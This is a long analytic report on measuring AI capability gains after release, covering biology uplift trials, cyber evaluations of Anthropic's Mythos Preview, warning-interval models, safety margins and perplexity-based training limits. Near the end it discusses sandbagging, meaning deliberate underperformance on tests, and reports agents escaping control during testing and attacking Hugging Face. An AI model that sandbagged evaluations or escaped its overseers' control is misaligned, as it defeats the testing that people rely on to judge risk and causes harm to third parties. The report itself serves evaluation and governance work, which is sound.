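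Liu and colleagues found many such failures. In one case, GLM-5.3 dismissed the possibility that an additive would spoil a reaction and predicted a yield of 80%, but the measured yield was 0.5%. In another, the model ranked a molecule first even though a tool had reported that its formula was wrong, and ranked a candidate with the right formula second. The models also submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts at seven design tasks that had no solution.

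A better scaffold could prevent some of these errors by rejecting any answer that fails a check. It would not help with the yield prediction, because the model had no check to run and lacked the necessary chemistry knowledge. *TMCS* (2026), which describes an agent for designing molecules, provides some evidence that such checks help. Removing either the agent's tools or its memory of past examples made results worse, and removing the tools lowered the success rate more. The paper attributes this to the tools reliably rejecting invalid candidates.

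Computational biology also has room for large gains, though nobody has yet measured how much of the gain comes from the scaffold. In *BixBench3*, Koch and Hinks (2026) asked agents to carry out the data analysis for whole research studies. The 13 models scored between 0.00 and 0.48, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest. The average task took 6.8 hours, 102 million tokens and $43, and the longest attempts used more than a billion tokens. The highest-scoring agents used fewer tokens than some weaker ones, so a large budget did not make up for a weaker model. However, Koch and Hinks did not compare different budgets for the same model, so a larger budget might still help any one of them.

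### Trials with novices

In AISI's protocol-writing trial, the odds of success were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with a model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that interval would imply a success rate between 41% and 66% for the model group.

Those participants only had to write the protocol. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models also help novices carry out laboratory work. The researchers' organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together simulate producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the others could also use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind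 and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.76 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | 0.025 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing an advantage at least this large for the model group if models made no difference. Only the last row has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, but it leaves out people who dropped out or missed sessions, and it is one of many comparisons.

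The main result is nearly uninformative because only nine people completed all three tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, they estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The interval of 0.74 to 2.62 is consistent with anything from a moderate loss to more than a doubling.

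Signs of progress short of completion were clearer. A larger share of the model group completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and that group succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier. But both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and people who used the models became less convinced over time that the models helped.

The cell-culture result is an odds ratio of about 1.8, well below the 4.7 AISI found for writing a protocol. A physical bottleneck would produce some drop of this kind, but the two trials used different people, models and tasks, so the difference doesn't measure the bottleneck's size.

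AISI has also run its own laboratory studies, in which novices succeeded at hard tasks when they could use a model. Those who used it more were more likely to succeed, though they may have been more motivated. Hong and colleagues found no significant link between use and success at cell culture, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

### Mistakes that looked like poor bench skills

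A reanalysis of the Active Site trial suggests that wrong advice caused many of the cloning failures. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a library and a suitable method for joining them. A computer can work out both from the sequences.

The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also ordered wrong pieces. Because only 12 of the 56 made the correct plasmids, lack of hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND checked laboratory notebooks to see what people had used. They found that only 29 of the 77 had both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt.

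The 12 successes are therefore 41% of the people who had a workable plan. Overall success is the share with a workable plan multiplied by the share of those who carry it out:

12/77 = (29/77) × (12/29), or 16% = 38% × 41%

If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12, and the overall success rate would have doubled to 32%. This estimate is probably too high, because people who avoided or caught a model's mistakes may also have been more careful in the lab.

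Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poor prompts. That improvement comes from new models, so it is not a post-release gain. Tools helped a lot with sequences in *LABBench2*, so sequence software might have corrected some of the same mistakes in the 2025 models. It probably wouldn't have corrected all of them, because AISI's agents had such software and still put sequences in the wrong order.

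### How to measure the gain from a scaffold

These trials measure uplift, the difference between having a model and not having one. They don't measure the gain from a scaffold, which is the difference between a plain model and the same model with better tools. A model could help novices a great deal even if no scaffold improved on that help, or it could barely help them until someone connected it to the right software. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the effect of additional scaffolding and tools.

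Their participants also used the models lightly. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, about a seventieth of what an agent used on one average *BixBench3* task. Agents reread much of the same text, which inflates their count, but the gap is still very large. In the model group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph can show a problem that a novice can't describe. Novices who use a model often score lower on written biology tests than the model does alone, so trials with novices can miss much of what the model could contribute.

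A trial of scaffolds would need at least three groups:

- internet only;
- internet and a fixed model in an ordinary chat window;
- internet and the same model in a scaffold that can search, analyse sequences, check plans and ask for photographs.

The difference between the first two groups is the uplift, and the difference between the last two is the scaffold gain. The model's weights would have to stay the same throughout, but they changed during the Active Site trial because participants received access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those models came out.

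The number of people such a trial needs depends on the outcome it measures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in completion of the core tasks, it would need about 430 people per group. To detect a rise from 16% to 32% in completion of the cloning task, it would need about 110 per group. Tracking each step would show whether the scaffold improved the plan or the bench work.

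A cheaper design would use trained technicians instead of novices to carry out plans that the same model produced with and without the scaffold. The technicians would not know which plans were which. This would measure how much the scaffold improves the plans, but not the effect of any coaching the model gives while someone works.

### How much of the limit is physical

Some of the limit is certainly physical. More than half of the participants with a workable cloning plan still failed, and very few in either group completed all three core tasks.

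The researchers had expected novices to struggle with the hands-on skills of cell culture without a teacher, but more than half of the internet group succeeded. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their SecureBio colleagues argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on people's lack of laboratory experience. They base this on their roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not on an experiment.

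Limited bench skill reduces a scaffold's gain in percentage points, as in the earlier example of novices following protocols. But doubling the share of workable plans doubles the number of successes at any level of bench skill. Scaffolding therefore raises success rates by fewer percentage points in biology than in cyber, but not necessarily by a smaller proportion.

Models may also improve the bench work itself. AISI uses photographs to test models on problems such as contamination or an unclear instrument reading, and in mid-2025 models outperformed experts on these tests for the first time. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because images chosen for publication may be clearer than what people see in a laboratory. Neither set of tests shows whether a novice can act on a model's advice.

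Laboratory work can also have a clear measure of success. OpenAI tested whether a model could improve a standard reaction for joining DNA, and chose that reaction partly because its components are well controlled and its output is easy to measure. An agent can learn from repeated rounds of such an experiment much as it learns from failed software tests, though more slowly.

The view that biology is insensitive to scaffolds therefore rests mostly on a lack of tests. In work done on a computer, tools produce large gains in chemistry and on some biology tasks. Hong and colleagues describe earlier public laboratory trials as rare and mostly small or short, with ten participants or fewer in the pilots. Their own trial was much larger, but it gave everyone in the model group the same access and did not vary the scaffold.

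## Records of released models that later did more

Experiments hold most conditions constant, but when a model in use does something new, its weights, scaffold, computing budget and users may all have changed since anyone last tested it. The best-documented cases involve Anthropic's models and mostly concern cyber, though the most often cited one is not really a gain after release.

### Two tests of Mythos Preview

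Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave selected partners access. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. It could not complete Cooling Tower, the simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that this did not show a weakness with industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the simulation's office-computing sections.

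AISI then received a newer checkpoint, with different weights but the same product name. This checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI's limit on the ranges was 100 million tokens, so a larger budget does not explain the difference.

AISI's published estimate for Mythos Preview rose after release, but the version Anthropic's partners had did not improve. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes an early internal checkpoint and a much stronger version, which Anthropic gave its partners on April 7. AISI ran its first test before deployment and used the stronger version in its second. The partners therefore had the better model from the first day. The case is evidence that a pre-release test can understate a product's capabilities if the developer changes the weights after handing over a checkpoint.

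The range results alone are weak evidence of how much the weights mattered. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance would give the newer one six or more of their nine combined successes on The Last Ones about 18% of the time. It would give the newer one all three successes on Cooling Tower about 11% of the time, assuming the early checkpoint also had ten attempts. Other tests make a real improvement much more likely. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, on which the early checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5 and the April version was well ahead of both.

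Outsiders can make such comparisons only if the developer gives them access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI did not get to test the later Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch.

### Sixty hours on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme (a method of proving who sent a message) designed to resist quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview and one researcher found a much faster attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

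The attack uses a hidden symmetry in the lattice, the regular grid of points on which HAWK's security depends. Earlier work had proved that such a symmetry would permit an attack if someone could find it efficiently, but had not established whether anyone could do so in HAWK's lattice. For the smallest version of HAWK, the discovery cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, and no production system used HAWK.

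The scaffold resembled Claude Code, with several agents that could exchange messages, run mathematical software and read published research. One agent rejected the key idea too early, but a second pursued it and made it work. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas.

This achievement is not a measured gain, because nobody had seen Mythos Preview fail at the same problem in April. It may have been able to find the attack from the start. Anthropic also does not say which checkpoint it used. The $100,000 cost is about 10,000 times the average for AISI's cyber runs with a 50-million-token limit, which alone might explain why earlier testing had not revealed this level of ability.

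Anthropic's work on AES, a widely used cipher, comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. Researchers often study weakened versions of ciphers, and Anthropic wanted a better attack on AES with 7 of its 10 rounds of scrambling. Mythos Preview found no improvement in its first runs and ended them by reporting that there was "nothing easy to find". A researcher then wrote to it that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. The model responded by rewriting its own scaffold to look for new ideas.

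The researcher later sent the model three more messages, which contained no cryptography and urged it to aim for publishable work. Within days the model found a method that made the best previous attack 200 to 800 times faster. It had written about a billion tokens by the time it finished refining the attack. A tester who stopped after the first runs would have recorded a failure. But the prompt, scaffold and amount of computing all changed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

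### Better models or more searching

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May, the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws that Anthropic rated high or critical. Outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the model's more serious findings in open-source projects and confirmed 1,587 as real.

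Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so the surge could have come from the model or from the credits. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, but says it is unclear how much better it was at discovering them on a fixed budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

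Cloudflare, one of the partners, ran other leading models in the same scaffold and found that they caught many of the same bugs. Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6 in a test of website attacks. At equal estimated cost, however, a lower-priced model did better because it could work for longer. Ziegler's employer, XBOW, has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells automated penetration testing with a choice of models.

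If these comparisons hold more widely, models already in public use could have found many of the flaws earlier. Part of the surge would then come from people discovering late what older models could do.

### Longer working sessions and a mathematical result

Outside cyber, the best record of sustained use comes from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured the length of each turn, meaning how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

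The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic argues that it would have jumped at releases if new models were the only cause, and that existing models could work more independently than people let them. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among those with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, which suggests that they were still monitoring the agent.

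These figures measure how people use the agent more than what it can do. A slow agent also produces long turns, and gradual adoption of a new model could hide a sudden gain in capability. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. That looks more like a gain in performance, but the models and the product both changed in those months. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing quickly.

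Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. In July, Anthropic announced that the model had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous question in mathematics about when functions built from polynomials can be reversed. As with HAWK, the result shows what the model could do, but not that its ability had grown since June.

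### More connections to the outside world

A model's access can also grow after release. Many developers connect agents to outside services through MCP servers, small programs that offer tools in a standard format. AISI collected 27,899 public listings of these servers and classified more than 1,000 finance-related servers by how much autonomy they gave an agent. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a rising share of new servers let agents take actions such as transferring assets or trading, not just read and analyse data. AISI did not check whether the servers worked as their publishers claimed.

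*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) is a larger survey, covering 177,436 tools on 19,388 servers. Tools that change something outside the model, such as by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of servers that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Outsiders often connect a model to other software before its developer does. Someone published an unofficial server for Google Calendar in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built the same connection into its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. Models now speed up this work. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of the servers created in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025.

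The growth is uneven across fields. Software and other IT work accounts for 67% of the tools and about 90% of server downloads, while scientific research and technical analysis accounts for 5% of the tools. This pattern fits the expectation that autonomy gains more from new access than biology does, but it may just reflect who builds tools. A download also does not show that an agent used the tool, and Stein had download data for only about a fifth of the servers. Better models probably also increased demand for tools. The surveys measure growth in what agents can access, not in how well they perform.

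### Sorting the possible causes

| Record | New weights | Better scaffold | More compute | More skilled users | More people trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview re-test | Yes, before release | None reported | No | No | No |
| HAWK attack | Unknown | Team of agents | About $100,000 | Unlikely | Possible |
| Attack on weakened AES | Unknown | Rewritten by the model | About a billion tokens | Better prompting | Possible |
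| Glasswing flaws | Yes, compared with earlier models | Likely | Large credits | Possible | About 50 partners |
| Longer Claude Code turns | Some | Product improved | Longer turns use more | Yes | Yes |
| Jacobian conjecture | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Possible |
| Tool connections | Not measured | More access | Not measured | Not measured | More developers |

The last cause can produce a record without any gain. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a famous problem each time a team seriously tries. One team will probably fail, but 50 independent teams have a 39% chance of at least one success, by the retry formula. The first success would look like a new ability even if the weights, scaffold and budget had stayed the same.

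To find the cause, evaluators would have to run the old and new weights with both the old and new scaffolds, at the same budget. For a project like HAWK, ten runs of each of the four combinations would cost about $4 million. Evaluators would also have to keep the published attack out of the models' training data and search results. The old weights may also be unavailable, unless the developer has kept them or the model is open-weight.

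### Why cyber leaves more records

A successful attack on a computer system leaves evidence that others can check. Anthropic published code for the attack on the smallest version of HAWK, which anyone with a 96-core server can run in an expected time of about 3 hours and 42 minutes (The Hacker News, 2026). Even in cryptography, a result is harder to confirm when nobody can run the attack. The AES attack would need an impossible amount of data, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

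The public record can understate gains in fields where they are hard to confirm. Confirming a gain in biology can take weeks of laboratory work, and only large survey experiments revealed the difference in persuasion between the two GPT-4o versions. If released models achieved 100 new things in both cyber and biology, but observers confirmed and published 60 of them in cyber and only 5 in biology, the public record would suggest that cyber had gained twelve times as much. The Jacobian conjecture fits this pattern, because mathematicians can check a proof without a laboratory or a survey.

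Publication habits widen the gap. Security researchers normally disclose a flaw once its owner has had time to fix it, and companies that sell AI or security services gain publicity from impressive finds. AISI, by contrast, withholds the details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse. Safeguards also affect what ordinary users can discover. For example, Fable 5 passes certain questions about biology and cybersecurity to a different model, which makes its own abilities in those fields hard for the public to test.

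Some cyber gains also go unreported. Criminals have no reason to publish a successful method, and by late May Anthropic's partners still could not disclose most of the vulnerabilities they had found because the software remained unpatched. The number of known cases is therefore a poor guide to how much each field gained, and it probably overstates cyber's gains relative to the other fields.

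## How later gains shorten warning intervals, and how evaluation rules respond

An alarming test result is useful only if there is time to act on it. Gains in a released model can shorten this warning interval before a new model appears. A simple calculation shows how much time a gain can remove, and why that amount differs between cyber and fields where extra computing helps little.

### A model of the interval

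Suppose a test puts the best model's time horizon at h, and nobody can contain the danger once models reach a horizon of H. If the best horizon doubles every T months, the interval is the number of doublings left, multiplied by T:

interval = T · log₂(H/h)

A post-release gain multiplies the horizon by a factor g at once, so the interval becomes:

interval = T · log₂(H/h) − T · log₂(g)

The gain removes T · log₂(g) months, however far away the threshold is. If g is at least H/h, no time is left.

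AISI estimated that the best models of mid-2026 had a cyber horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task. The threshold used here is 14 hours, chosen only for illustration, since nobody has shown that hacking becomes impossible to contain at that length. That threshold is log₂(14/2), or 2.8, doublings away. At AISI's earlier estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, the warning interval is about 13 months.

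But AISI's estimate for the best models with 50 million tokens was already 14 hours. The twentyfold increase in the token budget accounts for all 2.8 doublings, with no change in the weights. A government that relied on the smaller test would wrongly think it had more than a year to prepare, because models had already reached the 14-hour level.

Smaller gains shorten the warning by less. If the horizon grew steadily between the two budgets, each doubling of the budget added about 0.65 of a doubling in horizon, which shortened the warning by three months. AISI's two weeks of scaffold work cut the tokens needed for a 25% success rate to about an eighth. If that saving also held on long tasks, it would shorten the warning by about nine months. However, AISI reported the saving at only that one success rate.

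The threshold H can also move. Defenders who use the same models to find and repair flaws make attacks harder, which raises H. Each doubling of H adds T months back to the warning interval.

### Faster progress

A doubling time of 4.7 months is probably too long for recent models. For models released over the past year, The Decoder gives doubling times of 67 to 91 days at the smaller budget and 40 to 50 days at the larger one. A larger budget therefore brings models closer to a threshold immediately and also shortens the time needed to close the remaining gap. The table shows both effects for a higher threshold of 56 hours, which is also only illustrative.

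| Budget and trend | Doublings left | Days per doubling | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens, trend since late 2024 | 4.8 | 143 | 23 months |
| 2.5 million tokens, past year's trend | 4.8 | 67–91 | 11–14 months |
| 50 million tokens, past year's trend at the smaller budget | 2 | 67–91 | 4–6 months |
| 50 million tokens, past year's trend at that budget | 2 | 40–50 | About 3 months |

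The warning interval is six to eight months shorter in the third row than in the second, and the steeper trend shortens it by another two or three. At the older rate, the same sevenfold gain in horizon removed 13 months. It removes less time now because new models would soon have reached the same horizon anyway, but the interval is also shorter to begin with.

### Who can afford the larger budget

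AISI's runs with the 50-million-token limit cost $10 on average, so almost anyone could pay for one. In this example, the extra ability stayed hidden because of the tester's token limit.

Money matters more for longer runs and for attacks on many targets. At about 20 cents per million tokens, a billion-token run would cost $200, and one such run against each of 1,000 companies would cost $200,000. A large ransomware group could pay that, but most individuals could not.

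AISI expects more people to be able to afford such budgets as token prices fall. If the price halved every six months, an illustrative assumption, someone who could afford only a twentieth of the necessary tokens would have to wait about 26 months (4.3 halvings) to get the same result from the same model. If new models also doubled the horizon every 4.7 months, the wait would fall to about 9 months.

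The same model therefore has different warning intervals for different attackers. The interval may be zero for a rich group and two years for someone with very little money. A company that hosts its own model can lengthen the interval by limiting how many tokens each customer may use, but it can't do this with an open-weight model.

### A field where extra tokens add little

When AISI ran models on the HealthBench questions, scores stopped rising at a small token budget. Because HealthBench measures points rather than time horizons, the warning interval is the number of points left to the threshold divided by the number that new models add each year. If the best score is 50, the threshold is 70, and new models add 10 points a year, the interval is two years. Raising the budget to 10 million tokens added an average of 0.3 points, which would shorten that interval by only 11 days.

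Tools could shorten the warning interval far more. If they added 15 points, the low end of their gains in the chemistry experiment, the interval would fall from 24 months to 6. A score that stays flat at higher token budgets therefore shows only that extra tokens add little. Testers would still have to try better tools and further training.

Laboratory work also takes time, however capable the model is, and few novices in the Active Site trial finished the core tasks in eight weeks. If a biological threat depends on such work, the weeks or months in the laboratory add to the warning interval that the model's abilities allow. A cyberattack, by contrast, can begin as soon as the agent is capable enough.

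### Safety margins

One remedy is to issue a warning well before a model reaches the threshold. In 2024, METR proposed a safety margin to cover later improvements made by the developer before the next evaluation and by malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if someone had stolen the weights.

METR's experiments on GPT-4 suggest that the margin should depend on whether the tester has the raw model or the finished one. OpenAI's further training of the raw model raised the score about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, while METR's later scaffold work added much less. A tester who has only the raw model therefore needs a margin of about one model generation, but a narrower one might be enough for a finished model.

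Risk researchers also tried to forecast how such improvements build up, since people keep adding them to a stolen or open-weight model. Their estimates were very rough, and they called for experiments on how well different improvements combine. If two improvements each double the horizon, together they might multiply it by anything from two to four. At 4.7 months per doubling, that would shorten the warning interval by 4.7 to 9.4 months.

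The interval model can turn a margin into a number. If people need R months to respond, the alarm has to go off at a horizon of:

alarm = H / (g · 2^(R/T))

The table uses a threshold of 14 hours, three months to respond and 4.7 months per doubling.

| Test | Further gain from budget (g) | Horizon at which to raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, 2.5 million tokens | 7 | 1 hour 17 minutes |
| Cyber, 50 million tokens | 1, if no one spends more | 9 hours |
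| A field where extra tokens add nothing | 1 | 9 hours |

A single margin for every field would be either too narrow for cyber or wider than necessary for the others. It would also go out of date. With a doubling time of 79 days, the middle of The Decoder's range for the smaller budget, the alarm in the first row would have to be set at about 54 minutes.

Developers' safety frameworks are the natural place for such margins. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, these frameworks describe when and how a company tests for dangerous abilities and how it uses the results in its decisions. They also specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with a basic technical background make and use biological weapons.

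A description in words still does not specify which score should trigger action. For example, OpenAI did not disclose its biology thresholds for gpt-oss, so outsiders cannot tell how much room it left for later gains. A company would need a value of g for each field to set margins by field, and nobody has measured g for laboratory biology.

### Testing with strong elicitation

A tester can measure much of g, rather than guess it, by giving the model a large budget and a good scaffold from the start. AISI now tests leading models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which a larger budget no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. In addition, it is trying to predict the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones.

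Cost is not yet a serious obstacle to cyber testing. At $10 a run, ten attempts at each of AISI's 78 capture-the-flag tasks would cost about $7,800. With budgets of 1.25 billion tokens, the same test would cost about $195,000, which a large developer could still afford.

However, strong tests can be dangerous, because models may cause harm during the tests meant to warn of it. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. In November, California's attorney general sued the company, alleging that it had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times during testing. According to the state, hundreds of agents escaped in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for more than two days.

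### Testing again after release

Even a very good test only shows what a model can do under the conditions at the time of testing. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* suggests assuming that those conditions will hold for a limited period, then repeating the evaluation as scaffolds and training methods improve.

Evaluating on a regular schedule suits gains that build up gradually, because no single event marks them. For example, if token prices halve every six months and the relation between budget and horizon holds, a fixed model's horizon would grow about 2.5-fold in a year for someone with a constant budget.

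Other gains call for a new test straight away. A new checkpoint should trigger one, since AISI's second test of Mythos Preview gave much higher results than its first. So should a new set of tools or a much better public scaffold. An evaluator could also run a few cheap tasks every month and repeat the full evaluation if scores rise by more than, say, half the safety margin.

Re-testing helps only if someone can act on the result. A company that hosts its own model can withdraw a tool, lower the token limit or take the model offline. Redwood Research's argument therefore depends on the AI software staying secure on the developer's servers.

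Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, so its margin at release has to cover every later gain for as long as people use it. Under the same price assumption, cheaper tokens alone would raise the model's horizon about 15-fold in three years. Defenders could still use a later test to learn what to prepare for.

### Whether good elicitation bounds the risk

Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as an evaluation that gives an upper bound on how dangerous a model will be in a particular use. Many published scores do not meet that standard. AISI points out that if performance is still rising when a test reaches its token limit, the score is a lower bound.

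The case for an upper bound is strongest for misuse by individuals. Redwood Research imagines a red team of 100 full-time contractors who play the attacker. They would probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model, and each would probably be more skilled. If this team can't get dangerous help from the model, a lone attacker probably can't either. Outsiders may later publish a better scaffold, but the red team can use it in the next test.

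The red team has much less of an advantage when the attacker is a state or a rich criminal group, which may have more skilled people and keep its methods secret. Redwood Research also concedes that a developer probably cannot imitate "the entirety of the ML research community", whose future methods could make an open-weight model much more dangerous.

A good red team can also miss an attack by chance. An attack that rarely works will probably fail for any one team, but one of many independent groups may succeed with it. The red team can make many attempts, but people with different ideas may find attacks it never thought to try.

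Another possible obstacle is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Fine-tuning on similar tasks can remove this behaviour, but only if the model also sandbags on those tasks. Redwood Research gives the example of ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags only on a task about secretly cooperating with other AIs, and that task is in the test set, the training never corrects it.

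A model that sandbags on only a few tasks may be caught because its scores form an odd pattern. If it sandbags on many, ordinary training is more likely to remove the behaviour, because developers work hard to improve those skills. Sandbagging is therefore easier to catch in programming than in unusual skills where nobody knows what score to expect.

Fine-tuning on human demonstrations can also hide a model's ability even when the model isn't deceptive, because its best strategy may not be one a human would use. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts. Training a model to copy the experts could make it perform worse. Reinforcement learning can find strategies that people would not demonstrate, but only if it explores widely enough.

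When a model is hosted and the attackers are individuals, strong elicitation with frequent re-testing gives a result fairly close to an upper bound on the capability they could get from it. If the weights are open, the attackers are powerful, or the model may recognise a test, developers should treat the result as a lower bound and add a margin.

### OpenAI's proposal for limits based on perplexity

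In late 2026, the leading developers began to discuss limits that do not depend on getting a model to perform a dangerous task. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared measure in his essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers calculate it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and before the later training that makes it a useful assistant. For a text of N tokens, the model gives each actual token x a probability p(x), based on the text before it. The loss L is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

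L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(x), and perplexity = e^L

A lower loss means better prediction. The Rupture Brief puts GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's unpublished code at about 0.99. That corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7, as if the model were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens at each step. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1.

Pachocki expects further major abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central proposal that developers agree not to cross a limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Pachocki also expects models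 to become more aware of when they are being tested, which would make ordinary elicitation less reliable.

The distance to such a limit gives another warning interval, which has recently become much shorter. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken 2.7 years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one.

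The newer rate is uncertain. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test text is small.

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more able than humans) may become relative to people. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows.

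On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. If cyber horizons double every 40 to 50 days, six weeks is about the time needed for one doubling, and 14 days is about a third of that. Progress may be delayed by less than this because other companies can continue.

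### Anthropic's reply and what perplexity misses

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing the company's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool that can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. One drawback of using it as a limit is that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

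OpenAI models with about the same loss can differ widely in capability. The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss near 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that o3 had about the same loss and scored 149. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 16.6 points a year. If the two indexes use the same scale, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 equal about 16 months of progress.

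Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, so nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later training and the move to reasoning models. A warning system based only on perplexity would have detected very little of that progress.

These were new models from the developer, but perplexity misses post-release gains for the same reason. It describes the model before anyone adds tools, a scaffold or a larger budget. A single model with a single perplexity can have both of AISI's horizons, 2 hours and 14 hours.

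Caputo (2025) raised this objection before the proposal was made, arguing in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws in several countries assumed progress would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. Limits on training compute have a related problem. Epoch AI notes that training methods turn compute into ability at different rates, so the same amount of compute can produce models of very different strength.

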